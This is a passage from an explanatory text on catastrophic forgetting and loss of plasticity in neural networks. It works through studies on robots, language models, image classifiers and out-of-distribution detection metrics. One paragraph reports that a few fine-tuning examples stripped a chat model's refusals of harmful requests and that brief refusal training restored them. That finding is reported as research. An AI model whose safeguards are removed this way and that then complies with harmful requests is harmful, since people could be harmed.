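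A network with two weights and no inner layers shows how much damage this can do. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the gradient at any input is the input itself. The weights (1, 0) fit the old input A = (1, 0), whose target is 1. The new input B = (0.6, 0.8) has a target of −1, but the network outputs 0.6. The overlap of B with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its overlap with A is 0.6, so the output on A falls by 0.06 each time training lowers the output on B by 0.1. The output on B has to fall by 1.6 to reach its target, which lowers the output on A by 0.96, from 1 to 0.04.

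| Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before training on B | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.04, −1.28), after training on B | 0.04 | −1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The weights (1, −2) fit both inputs, so the network had enough capacity. Training on B alone cannot reach them because every step is a multiple of B, so the weights can only move along one line. If training alternates between fitting A and fitting B, the weights can leave that line and approach (1, −2), and the error on A after each turn on B shrinks from 0.96 to 0.35 to 0.12. Mixing old examples into the training data works for the same reason.

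Most networks also add a constant bias to the output. Its gradient is 1 for every input, so it adds 1 to the overlap between every pair of inputs. Two inputs therefore interfere even if they have nothing else in common.

In other cases, a network may lack the capacity to fit both the old and the new data. If the two-weight network also had to output 1 on the input (0, 1), no weights would fit all three examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained small language models on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model close to its capacity could not learn more without overwriting what it had already learned. In models with spare capacity, a low learning rate (the step size η) reduced forgetting, but training took many more steps.

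In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described this loss of accuracy in networks that learn one task after another and called it "catastrophic interference". Researchers have since reported it in image classifiers, agents that learn by trial and error, and large language models.

### A robot trained only on its difficult moments

In the two-weight example, the network at least learned the new input. In a robot experiment, fine-tuning ruined performance even on the tasks that the new data came from.

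In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) trained π0-FAST on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. π0-FAST is a large model that takes a written instruction, camera images and the robot's position and outputs a short sequence of movements. When tested on ten LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts at each, it succeeded in 59.8% of attempts. They then collected new data for five tasks on which it did poorly. A separate program used the model's uncertainty to estimate when the robot needed help. At the first such moment in each attempt, the researchers reset the simulator to that state and recorded an expert finishing the task from there.

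The table gives the success rate at the best checkpoint of each training run. The model rescales positions and movements using statistics of its training data, and the researchers either kept the old statistics or recomputed them.

| Training data | Statistics | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Old | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| New data only | Old | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
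| Old and new data | Old | 61.6% | 34.4% | 88.8% |
| Old and new data | Recomputed | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

After training on the new data alone, the robot succeeded once in 250 attempts at the five tasks it had new demonstrations for. The best checkpoint was the earliest tested, at 1,000 steps. Overall success was 8.4% after 3,000 steps and 2.6% after 5,000. Keeping the old statistics limited the damage, since with recomputed statistics the robot failed every attempt at all three checkpoints.

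Karli and Fitzgerald compare the 28.4% with the 72.4% from training on old and new data together, but those two runs also used different statistics. The fairer comparison is with 61.6%, which still leaves a gap of 33 percentage points, so the missing old data caused most of the harm. The gain over the original model, however, depended on both the new demonstrations and the recomputed statistics.

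Karli and Fitzgerald attribute the damage to new data that were too narrow. The demonstrations concentrated on difficult moments, which made them useful but meant they covered little of what the robot already did well. This narrowness may also explain the 0.4%. A demonstration that starts partway through a task doesn't show how to get that far, and a robot that can no longer perform the opening moves never reaches the part it practised. The experiment did not test this directly, because none of the runs on new data alone used demonstrations that started at the beginning. It also covered only one family of models in simulation.

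### Language models that learn unfamiliar facts

Developers fine-tune language models on example questions and answers, and some of the answers contain facts the model did not learn in its earlier training on general text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how such facts affect those a model already has. To hallucinate here means to give a false answer as if it were true.

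The researchers first sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could answer them before fine-tuning. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. Each time, they took its most likely answer and 16 more chosen partly at random. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of different kinds of questions and tested it on other questions. They recorded its accuracy when it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when it had fitted every training example.

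| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Model's top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training on unknown facts made the model wrong about almost half of the facts it had always got right. Long training on familiar facts did almost no harm, so the number of training passes alone cannot explain the lost accuracy.

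The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At its best point it had fitted most of the known examples in a mixed dataset but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the data made little difference. The harm came later, as it fitted them. Across all the mixtures, a simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples fitted / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples fitted / all examples)

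If half the training examples are unknown to the model, fitting all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. This matches the measured fall from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" avoided the fall. The model then answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but it was right on 61.8% of those, however long it trained.

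Fitting unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of questions absent from the fine-tuning data. Learning where an obscure place is, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns to give answers it has no basis for. They tested only one model, because sorting the questions took more than 15 million runs.

Later experiments on other models found the same loss but suggest that interference causes it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned three open models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy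 stayed at about 96%.

The researchers then invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, but by at most 4 points after training on a million identifiers.

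The damage depended on how similar the new names were to real ones. A shortage of capacity would have caused similar losses in both cases, since the number of new facts was the same, and a general habit of answering without a basis should also have developed in both. The researchers made intermediate names by replacing one or two parts of a name-like place with pieces of an identifier, and measured how closely the model's features for each kind of name resembled those for real cities. As the similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss after learning 10,000 facts rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

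This is what the overlap formula predicts. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that links a key, the features of the subject, to an answer. When it learns a new fact, the score of each possible answer for an old subject changes by roughly

η · (effect on that answer's score) · (key of new subject · key of old subject)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys. An identifier's key overlaps much less with Milan's, so learning that the identifier is in Greece barely changes the score of "Greece" for Milan.

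The experiment is evidence against a habit of guessing on every question, but not against a narrower one. If a model learned to guess when it saw an unfamiliar place name, that habit would also carry over mainly to similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers to them become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Some of the damage may therefore come from a general shift towards the new answers, not only from confusion between similar subjects.

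### Has the network lost the old ability or only access to it?

In the two-weight example, the output on A fell to 0.04, and the weights kept no record that it had once been 1. A large network can fail differently: its weights may still hold a fact that it no longer outputs. An early hint of this came in 1987, when Hinton and Plaut found that after a network had forgotten a set of associations, retraining it on some of them could restore the others. Kotha and colleagues (2024) showed that a different prompt can bring back abilities that a language model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning.

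In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test with invented biographies. They trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 people, such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

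Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model still had the old facts. They took copies of it from different points in training, briefly trained each copy on questions about half of the old facts, and tested it on the other half. The training half contained none of the answers in the test half, so a model that had lost those answers would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. The researchers call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply it to a particular kind of question. Early in the new training, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, so the first steps undid this alignment.

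The researchers found a similar result with refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful test request at first, but none after ten rounds of training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored the refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography result, because refusing is a simple behaviour that the model might have learned afresh from ten examples, whereas it could not have learned thousands of untested birthdays that way.

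### A collapse that partly reverses by itself

Zheng and colleagues needed old questions to bring the answers back. But in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where training on the new facts alone first hides the old facts and then partly restores them.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. For every attribute, such as hometown, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using only the first half for A and only the second for B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from the second half, accuracy on B held up at first, but accuracy on A collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded. In a model with the usual types of layer,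 accuracy on A fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93% and later sank to 75%. In a simpler model without some of those layers, it fell as low as 12%.

The collapse comes from what all the questions have in common. "The hometown of Ann is" and "The hometown of Bob is" produce similar features whoever the person is. Palit and colleagues represent this in a small mathematical model, in which fact i has the key

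k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is a part that all keys share, e_i is a random part specific to the fact, and α sets the size of the shared part. All these parts have length 1. In a space with many dimensions the random parts are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. During training on the new facts, the features h_a of an old fact therefore change at the rate

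rate of change of h_a = −average over new facts b of (k_a · k_b) · δ_b ≈ −α · (average of δ_b)

where δ_b is the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its features. The result on the right is the same for every old fact, so all of their features move together. If the new answers come from both halves, the gradients mostly cancel in the average. If they all come from the second half, the gradients agree, and the common shift raises the scores of second-half answers for every question.

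Suppose the model scores possible hometowns for a person from the earlier data, giving 5 to the right answer, Boston, 3 to the next-highest city in the first half and 2 to the highest in the second. A shift that adds 4 to every second-half city makes the model answer wrongly, since 6 is more than 5. But Boston still scores highest in its own half, so the model still has the information that singled it out. When its accuracy on A was lowest, the simpler transformer answered only 12% of the questions about A correctly, but the right answer still ranked first within its half for 86% of all the questions about A.

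The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the overall size of the features fixed, so the part specific to each fact shrinks as the common shift grows. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally large, the specific part is 71% of the size it would be alone. If the shift is three times as large as the specific part, the specific part is 32% of that size.

Early in fine-tuning, this shrinking reduces the loss because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Learning each new fact individually takes longer. In the simulations, with α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the common part of the gradients entered every fact's features with a weight of 0.5, while a new fact's own gradient entered its features with a weight of 1/128. Once the specific parts point to the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and gradient descent reduces it. This also uncovers the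 specific parts of the old facts, even though the old facts are not in the fine-tuning data.

The mathematical model produced this sequence only under three conditions. First, the keys had to share a component. With a smaller α, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. Second, the new answers had to be concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. Answers drawn from the whole vocabulary also caused only gradual forgetting. Third, the network needed normalisation. Without it, or with a ReLU in its place, accuracy on the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

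Erosion has a separate cause. The random parts of the keys overlap slightly, so the network's output for each old fact also drifts a little towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. Nothing reverses this drift, and it accumulates as long as the new facts still produce errors. The recovery is also incomplete because the output weights keep some of their bias towards the new answers.

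### Testing the explanation in trained models

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the common shift from trained models. In the transformer with the usual layers, they subtracted the average change in the logits over all the old facts about the same attribute. When accuracy on A was lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%. In the simpler transformer, the subtraction also removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. Keeping only the average change in the same model produced a shallower collapse and recovery.

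They also varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step in the simpler transformer. The low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model always answered 36% to 44% of the new questions correctly at that point. This supports the claim that learning the new facts ends the collapse. With a quarter as many new people, the percentage rose to 89%, so it is not a general threshold.

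A model trained on ordinary text may not meet the three conditions as closely, so the researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked its accuracy on 422 facts, which started at 87%. In one run they taught it facts about invented people, whose names gave no clue to the answers. In another they taught it which companies made certain real products, whose type gave a clue to the kind of company. None of the new answers began with the same word fragment as an old one.

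In both runs, the researchers then edited copies of the model. In each weight matrix of the main layers, they removed the change along the single direction that accounted for the most change since fine-tuning began. Removing a change of the same size along a random direction did not affect accuracy on the old facts.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, before edit | Old facts, after edit | New facts, before edit | New facts, after edit |
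|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

With invented people, accuracy on the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost nothing new. It then partly recovered before eroding again, and at step 400 it was less than half of the original 87%. With real products, accuracy never recovered and kept falling after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues argue that there was no recovery because the common shift still helped the model choose among the new answers, so training did not undo it. This part of the account is less certain because the two sets of facts also differed in other ways and the researchers studied only one pretrained model.

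The edit also removed much of the new learning, so it may have just returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To test this, the researchers compared edited and unedited models that had learned equally many new facts. When the models in the product run knew 34% of the new facts, the edited one got 88% of the old facts right and the unedited one got 73%. When they knew 66%, the edited one got 79% and the unedited one got 72%. So the edit did recover some old knowledge that was present but hidden, though its advantage was much smaller than it appears from the table alone.

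### Forgetting in other tasks

These experiments concern facts with short answers, and even there some of the loss was real. In the mathematical model, removing the common shift restored group A but barely helped group B, whose answers came from the same half as the new ones. Group B's facts eroded steadily. A hospital that fine-tunes a classifier on its own X-rays normally keeps the same labels, so its situation may be closer to group B, or to the run in which new answers came from both halves. Neither case gives much reason to expect accuracy on the old X-rays to return with further training.

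There is separate evidence that forgetting in image classifiers happens partly because the network no longer uses information it still contains. Palit and colleagues cite studies in which researchers trained a new output layer on a network's features and recovered old tasks that the network itself no longer solved. Training that layer required labelled examples from the old tasks, and without it the network still gives wrong answers.

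Nobody has shown whether the robot in *RECALL* lost its skills or only access to them. Its success rate kept falling through 5,000 steps. But one bad movement can make a task fail, so the robot could still have many intact skills even with a success rate near zero. Researchers could help settle this by adapting the test that Zheng and colleagues used on biographies. They would briefly retrain the damaged model on demonstrations of a few old tasks, then measure whether success returned on the others.

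## Does a trained network become worse at learning?

Keeping the old examples in the training data prevents most forgetting, but a warm start can still produce a less accurate network than joint retraining, even when all the data come from the same source. Ash and Adams tested this by randomly splitting collections of images in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on all the images, and trained another on all the images from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well. The table shows their accuracy on held-out images.

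| Network and images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Simple three-layer network, house numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

These results are for Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Logistic regression has no inner layers, and its loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, so the starting point hardly matters. Networks with inner layers can fit the same training data in many ways, and the starting point influences which one training reaches.

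Just a few passes through the first half of the images lowered the final accuracy. When the images arrived 1,000 at a time, the accuracy gap between warm and fresh starts widened as the collection grew.

Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so training had in effect discarded the warm start.

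Pretraining is also a kind of warm start, and it often helps. Whether a warm start helps seems to depend largely on the amount of new data. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one collection of images and then on part of another, the earlier training usually helped if that part was small. With more new data, training from scratch often did better.

### Shrinking the weights before training again

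At the beginning of the second phase, a warm-started network already fits the old images, so their gradients are small. The new images produce much larger gradients and dominate the early steps. Ash and Adams reduced this imbalance with a method called shrink and perturb, which changes every weight once before training resumes:

new weight = λ · old weight + small random noise

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies all the logits by λ^L. The network's top class stays the same, but its predictions become less confident.

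Suppose a three-layer network with two classes gives the right class a logit lead of 10 on an old image and the wrong class a lead of 1 on a new image. The right class then has a probability of 99.995% on the old image and 27% on the new one, so the gradient on the logits is about 16,000 times as large for the new image. With λ = 0.6, the leads shrink by a factor of 0.6³, to 2.16 and 0.216, and the new image's gradient is only about five times as large.

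In the test that added 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 and a little noise gave the same accuracy as a fresh start after each addition, with much less training. Smaller values of λ sometimes gave higher accuracy than a fresh start, but training took longer than with λ = 0.6.

The imbalance probably does not fully explain the gap. Shrinking only the last layer also lowers confidence on the old images, but it did not close the gap, and neither did penalising confidence during training.

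### Thousands of tasks in a row

The experiment with two halves changes the data only once. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied networks that had to keep learning for much longer. In their first test, Continual ImageNet, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as stop signs and school buses, from 600 small pictures of each. It then moved on to another pair. For each new pair, the researchers reset the output weights but kept all the others.

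The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did no better than a linear network, which has no inner layers. The researchers call this decline "loss of plasticity". Unlike forgetting, it affects the task the network is currently learning rather than tasks it learned before.

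The second test is closer to what a developer does when repeatedly adding classes to a classifier. An 18-layer ResNet started with five CIFAR-100 classes and received five more at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

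In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by trial and error. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, and the robot learned less well after each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The data it learned from still changed in this case, because the robot's own behaviour changed.

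### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in these networks had become inactive. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, a small change to its incoming weights has no effect on its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Gradient descent then doesn't change them, and the unit stays inactive unless the signals reaching it change.

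Units can also become duplicates. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent cannot separate units that are exact copies, because copies receive the same gradients. They tested this by building a large network out of copies of a smaller one's units. Ordinary gradient descent and Adam both left the copies identical. In simple networks, a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to make the copies start to diverge. Vision transformers also left the duplicated state after a small disturbance, but they stayed close to it.

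Another possible cause is the growth of the weights, which makes each training step less effective. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this with an effective learning rate. In a network where normalisation cancels the overall size of the weights, it is

effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and η / ‖θ‖ for Adam

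where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ the overall size of the weights. If the weights become three times as large, the gradient becomes a third as large, and a step of any given size changes the weights by a third as much in proportion. The effective rate therefore drops to a ninth. Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so its effective rate drops only to a third.

The features can also lose rank, meaning they vary in fewer independent ways. If a layer computes 512 features but all of them are combinations of ten patterns, the output layer can use only those ten. Joudaki and colleagues argue that this compression helps with the current task, because a network can separate a few classes well with a few strong patterns. A later task may depend on distinctions the network has discarded. When they trained several kinds of network on 40 successive tasks of five classes each, accuracy on the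 training data fell as inactive or duplicate units accumulated, though this correlation does not prove that the units caused the fall.

### Replacing unused units

Dohare and colleagues designed a method called continual backpropagation to keep units from going to waste. After each training step, it updates a score for how much every unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · (sum of the absolute outgoing weights)

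Here u is the unit's score and h is its current output. The method periodically replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not change the network's output at first. New units are exempt from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 test, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.

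Continual backpropagation gave the best results on Continual ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it eliminated the loss of learning ability and reached a final accuracy of 76.1%. Shrink and perturb, applied in small amounts at every step, also worked well on Continual ImageNet but only reduced the loss of learning ability on CIFAR-100. An L2 penalty on large weights was enough to keep networks learning well through at least 5,000 Continual ImageNet tasks.

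The method can also help after the damage has occurred. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on five million examples of a slowly changing regression task and switched from ordinary gradient descent to continual backpropagation halfway through. Error had been rising and feature rank had been falling, but both trends reversed after the switch.

The evidence on normalisation is less consistent. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, dropout and Adam all worsened the loss of plasticity. But in Joudaki and colleagues' experiments, normalisation generally preserved the rank of the features and limited the number of inactive and duplicate units. Normalisation may keep units active while the weights continue to grow. If so, its overall effect would depend on the task and the learning rate.

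### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

Loss of plasticity can refer to two failures. A network may be unable to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but do poorly on other inputs from the same source. The warm-started image classifiers had only the second problem. Either failure would lower test accuracy on Continual ImageNet, so test accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

Liu and Mou (2026) tested fitting and generalisation separately in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* To measure fitting, they gave handwritten digits random labels and changed the labels for every task. Random labels follow no rule, so this test measures only whether the network can still memorise. A four-layer network fitted 100% of the labels at first but did no better than guessing after 50 tasks. To measure generalisation, they rearranged the pixels of handwritten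 characters differently for each task and tested the network on held-out characters. Accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks. The two tests differ in difficulty, so these results do not show that fitting is generally more fragile than generalisation.

A remedy for one failure may not work for the other. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10% of an image collection and then on all of it. Continual backpropagation and two other methods that reset individual units did poorly on held-out images, and also when the researchers added new classes in 20 stages. The second result seems to contradict the success of continual backpropagation on CIFAR-100. But Han and colleagues used a small vision transformer for CIFAR-100 instead of a ResNet, so the results may depend on the type of network.

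### Does gradual change prevent the loss?

Most of these tests switch tasks abruptly, but many real shifts are gradual. Liu and Mou therefore inserted intermediate stages between tasks. For the randomly labelled digits, they gradually blended each old label into an even mixture of all ten labels, then blended that mixture into the new label. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. It stayed nearly perfect when they changed in steps of 2%, and larger steps gave results in between.

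The even mixture may itself have helped. Halfway through each transition, the network is learning to give every digit the same probability, which could partly erase the labels it had memorised. However, the researchers also tried a method without this midpoint, in which they gradually increased the share of training examples from the new task. This worked well for a small language model that had to learn a series of ciphers.

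Liu and Mou also proved that gradient descent can follow a solution as the task changes, if each change is small and the loss around the solution is shaped like a smooth bowl. The proof does not show that real networks meet these conditions. Gradual change also cannot fully solve the problem, because the warm-start gap appears even when the old and new data come from the same source.

### Does scale protect language models?

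In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained each of eight transformers on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. The models had between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents words. Training on each language lasted five billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the whole sequence then repeated. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

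At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. This decline started immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a formula to the turning points:

T = 0.000013 · P^0.8269

where T is the number of turns before the decline begins and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a turning point after 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion weights, it predicts about 9 trillion tokens.

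These predictions go far beyond the largest model tested, and the formula did not fit some of the smaller models well. The predictions are consistent with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues (2025), in which models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of pretraining. In the same study, models with seven billion weights showed no consistent effect at two trillion tokens.

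The turning point marks only when a model stops getting better at learning Vietnamese. At that point, the model may still learn it faster than it did after the first cycle. The changes were also small. In the largest model, the area under the loss curve had improved by just over 1.5% before the decline began. The experiment therefore shows that larger models are not immune to this decline, but it doesn't show that they soon become poor learners.

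Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same eventual decline when they trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the model with 27 million weights was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. When the languages alternated, it reached that point after 320 billion tokens. Abrupt changes may therefore speed up the decline, but they are not necessary for it.

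### Can internal measurements predict it?

If inactive units, large weights or low rank caused the loss of plasticity, a developer could monitor them and act before the network stopped learning well. In the language models, none of the internal measurements reliably tracked the decline. In the model with 106 million weights, the weights shrank on average for 12 cycles while learning got worse, and in the model with 53 million, they grew while learning improved. The model with 12 million weights had the most severe decline, but its share of nearly inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle.

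*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that high feature rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. In one example, a network with one hidden layer has to fit 100 inputs. The target is 1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The features have a rank of 98, close to the maximum of 100, but they are all zero for the two inputs with non-zero targets. The output weights also start at zero, so every gradient is zero and the network never improves. A wide enough network with random weights, however, can remove most of the error in a single step.

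Rank is misleading here because it does not depend on the labels. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that does, called optimization readiness:

readiness = (‖g‖² / loss) · (‖g‖² / average of ‖g_batch‖²)

g is the gradient over all the data for the new task, and g_batch is the gradient on a small batch. The first factor is large when g is large relative to the remaining loss. The second is close to 1 when batches give similar gradients and close to 0 when the gradients mostly cancel out.

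The researchers saved copies of small networks at many points during long sequences of tasks, then measured how much one training step on a new task reduced each copy's loss. The table shows how often each measure identified the better learner in a pair of copies.

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Digits with rearranged pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Effective rank of the features | 69.8% | 85.8% |
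| Share of active units | 67.1% | 34.6% |

Readiness also did well over 100 steps, scoring 97.7% on the regression task. But it needs labelled data from the new task, so it cannot warn a developer before that task arrives. Once the data are available, a short trial run would provide similar information. The formula may also be more complicated than necessary. When copies trained on digits had to learn to classify pictures of clothing, readiness ranked 97.1% of pairs correctly, while the squared size of the gradient alone ranked 96.5% correctly. Neither measure shows whether a network that fits the new data will generalise from them.

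### Raising the learning rate or partly resetting the weights

If large weights make training steps too small, a higher learning rate should help. Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on all of it for 70 more. They raised the learning rate again for the second phase, then gradually lowered it. When they also kept the overall size of the weights constant, the final accuracy was the same whatever share of the images the network had started with. When they let the weights grow, final accuracy still depended on that share, even with the same learning rates.

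This is good evidence that the effective learning rate affects the warm-start gap, but not that the method saves time, since every network trained for the same number of passes. Ash and Adams had already found learning rates that closed the gap, but at those rates warm-starting no longer saved time.

A higher learning rate can also help a network generalise after it has memorised its training data. Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 117, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 117. It quickly memorised the fifth of all possible pairs it was trained on, but it failed on the others. Raising the learning rate to 0.01, even after several hundred thousand steps, made it learn the general rule, while raising it to 0.001 did not. In video games, however, high rates sometimes made learning unstable. Results improved when the researchers repeatedly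 raised and lowered the rate early in training and then kept it low.

FIRE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, changes the weights instead. Before training on new data, it replaces each chosen weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

W′ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

The new matrix passes on signals in all input directions with equal strength, while staying as close as possible to the old one. Han and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that matrices close to this form limit the number of inactive units and the loss of rank. The calculation took 0.06 seconds for one image network. After a warm start from 10% of the images, FIRE beat every alternative on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. On CIFAR-100, a method that shrinks weights according to the new data did better.

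Discarding all the weights is not always a good alternative. Han and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. Longer training on Wikipedia alone made the model worse at learning the mixture, but starting again from random weights was no better than continuing. FIRE did better than both. All of these experiments kept the old data available, so they do not show how much a partial reset would increase forgetting if that data were unavailable.

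## How does a detector decide that an input is unfamiliar?

An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold. By the usual convention, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the detector accepts x if the score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Most detectors use an already trained network and leave its weights unchanged.

### Measuring how well a score separates inputs

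Suppose a detector gives three ID images scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD images scores of 0.80 and 0.40. No threshold sorts all five correctly. A threshold of 0.85 rejects the ID image that scored 0.60, and a threshold of 0.50 accepts the OOD image that scored 0.80.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. In the example, the ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

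FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, which requires a threshold of 0.60. At that threshold, the detector accepts one of the two OOD images, so FPR95 is 50%.

Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) measures the share of ID inputs that cause false alarms when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching both OOD images requires a threshold above 0.80, which rejects one of the three ID images, so the false-alarm rate is 33%.

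Developers can set a threshold using in-distribution data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for a detector that measures distance from the training data. The developer picks an acceptable rate of false alarms, computes the distance for every reference example and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. With 10,000 examples and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. This controls how many familiar inputs the detector rejects, but not how many unfamiliar ones it accepts.

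### Scores from the network's outputs

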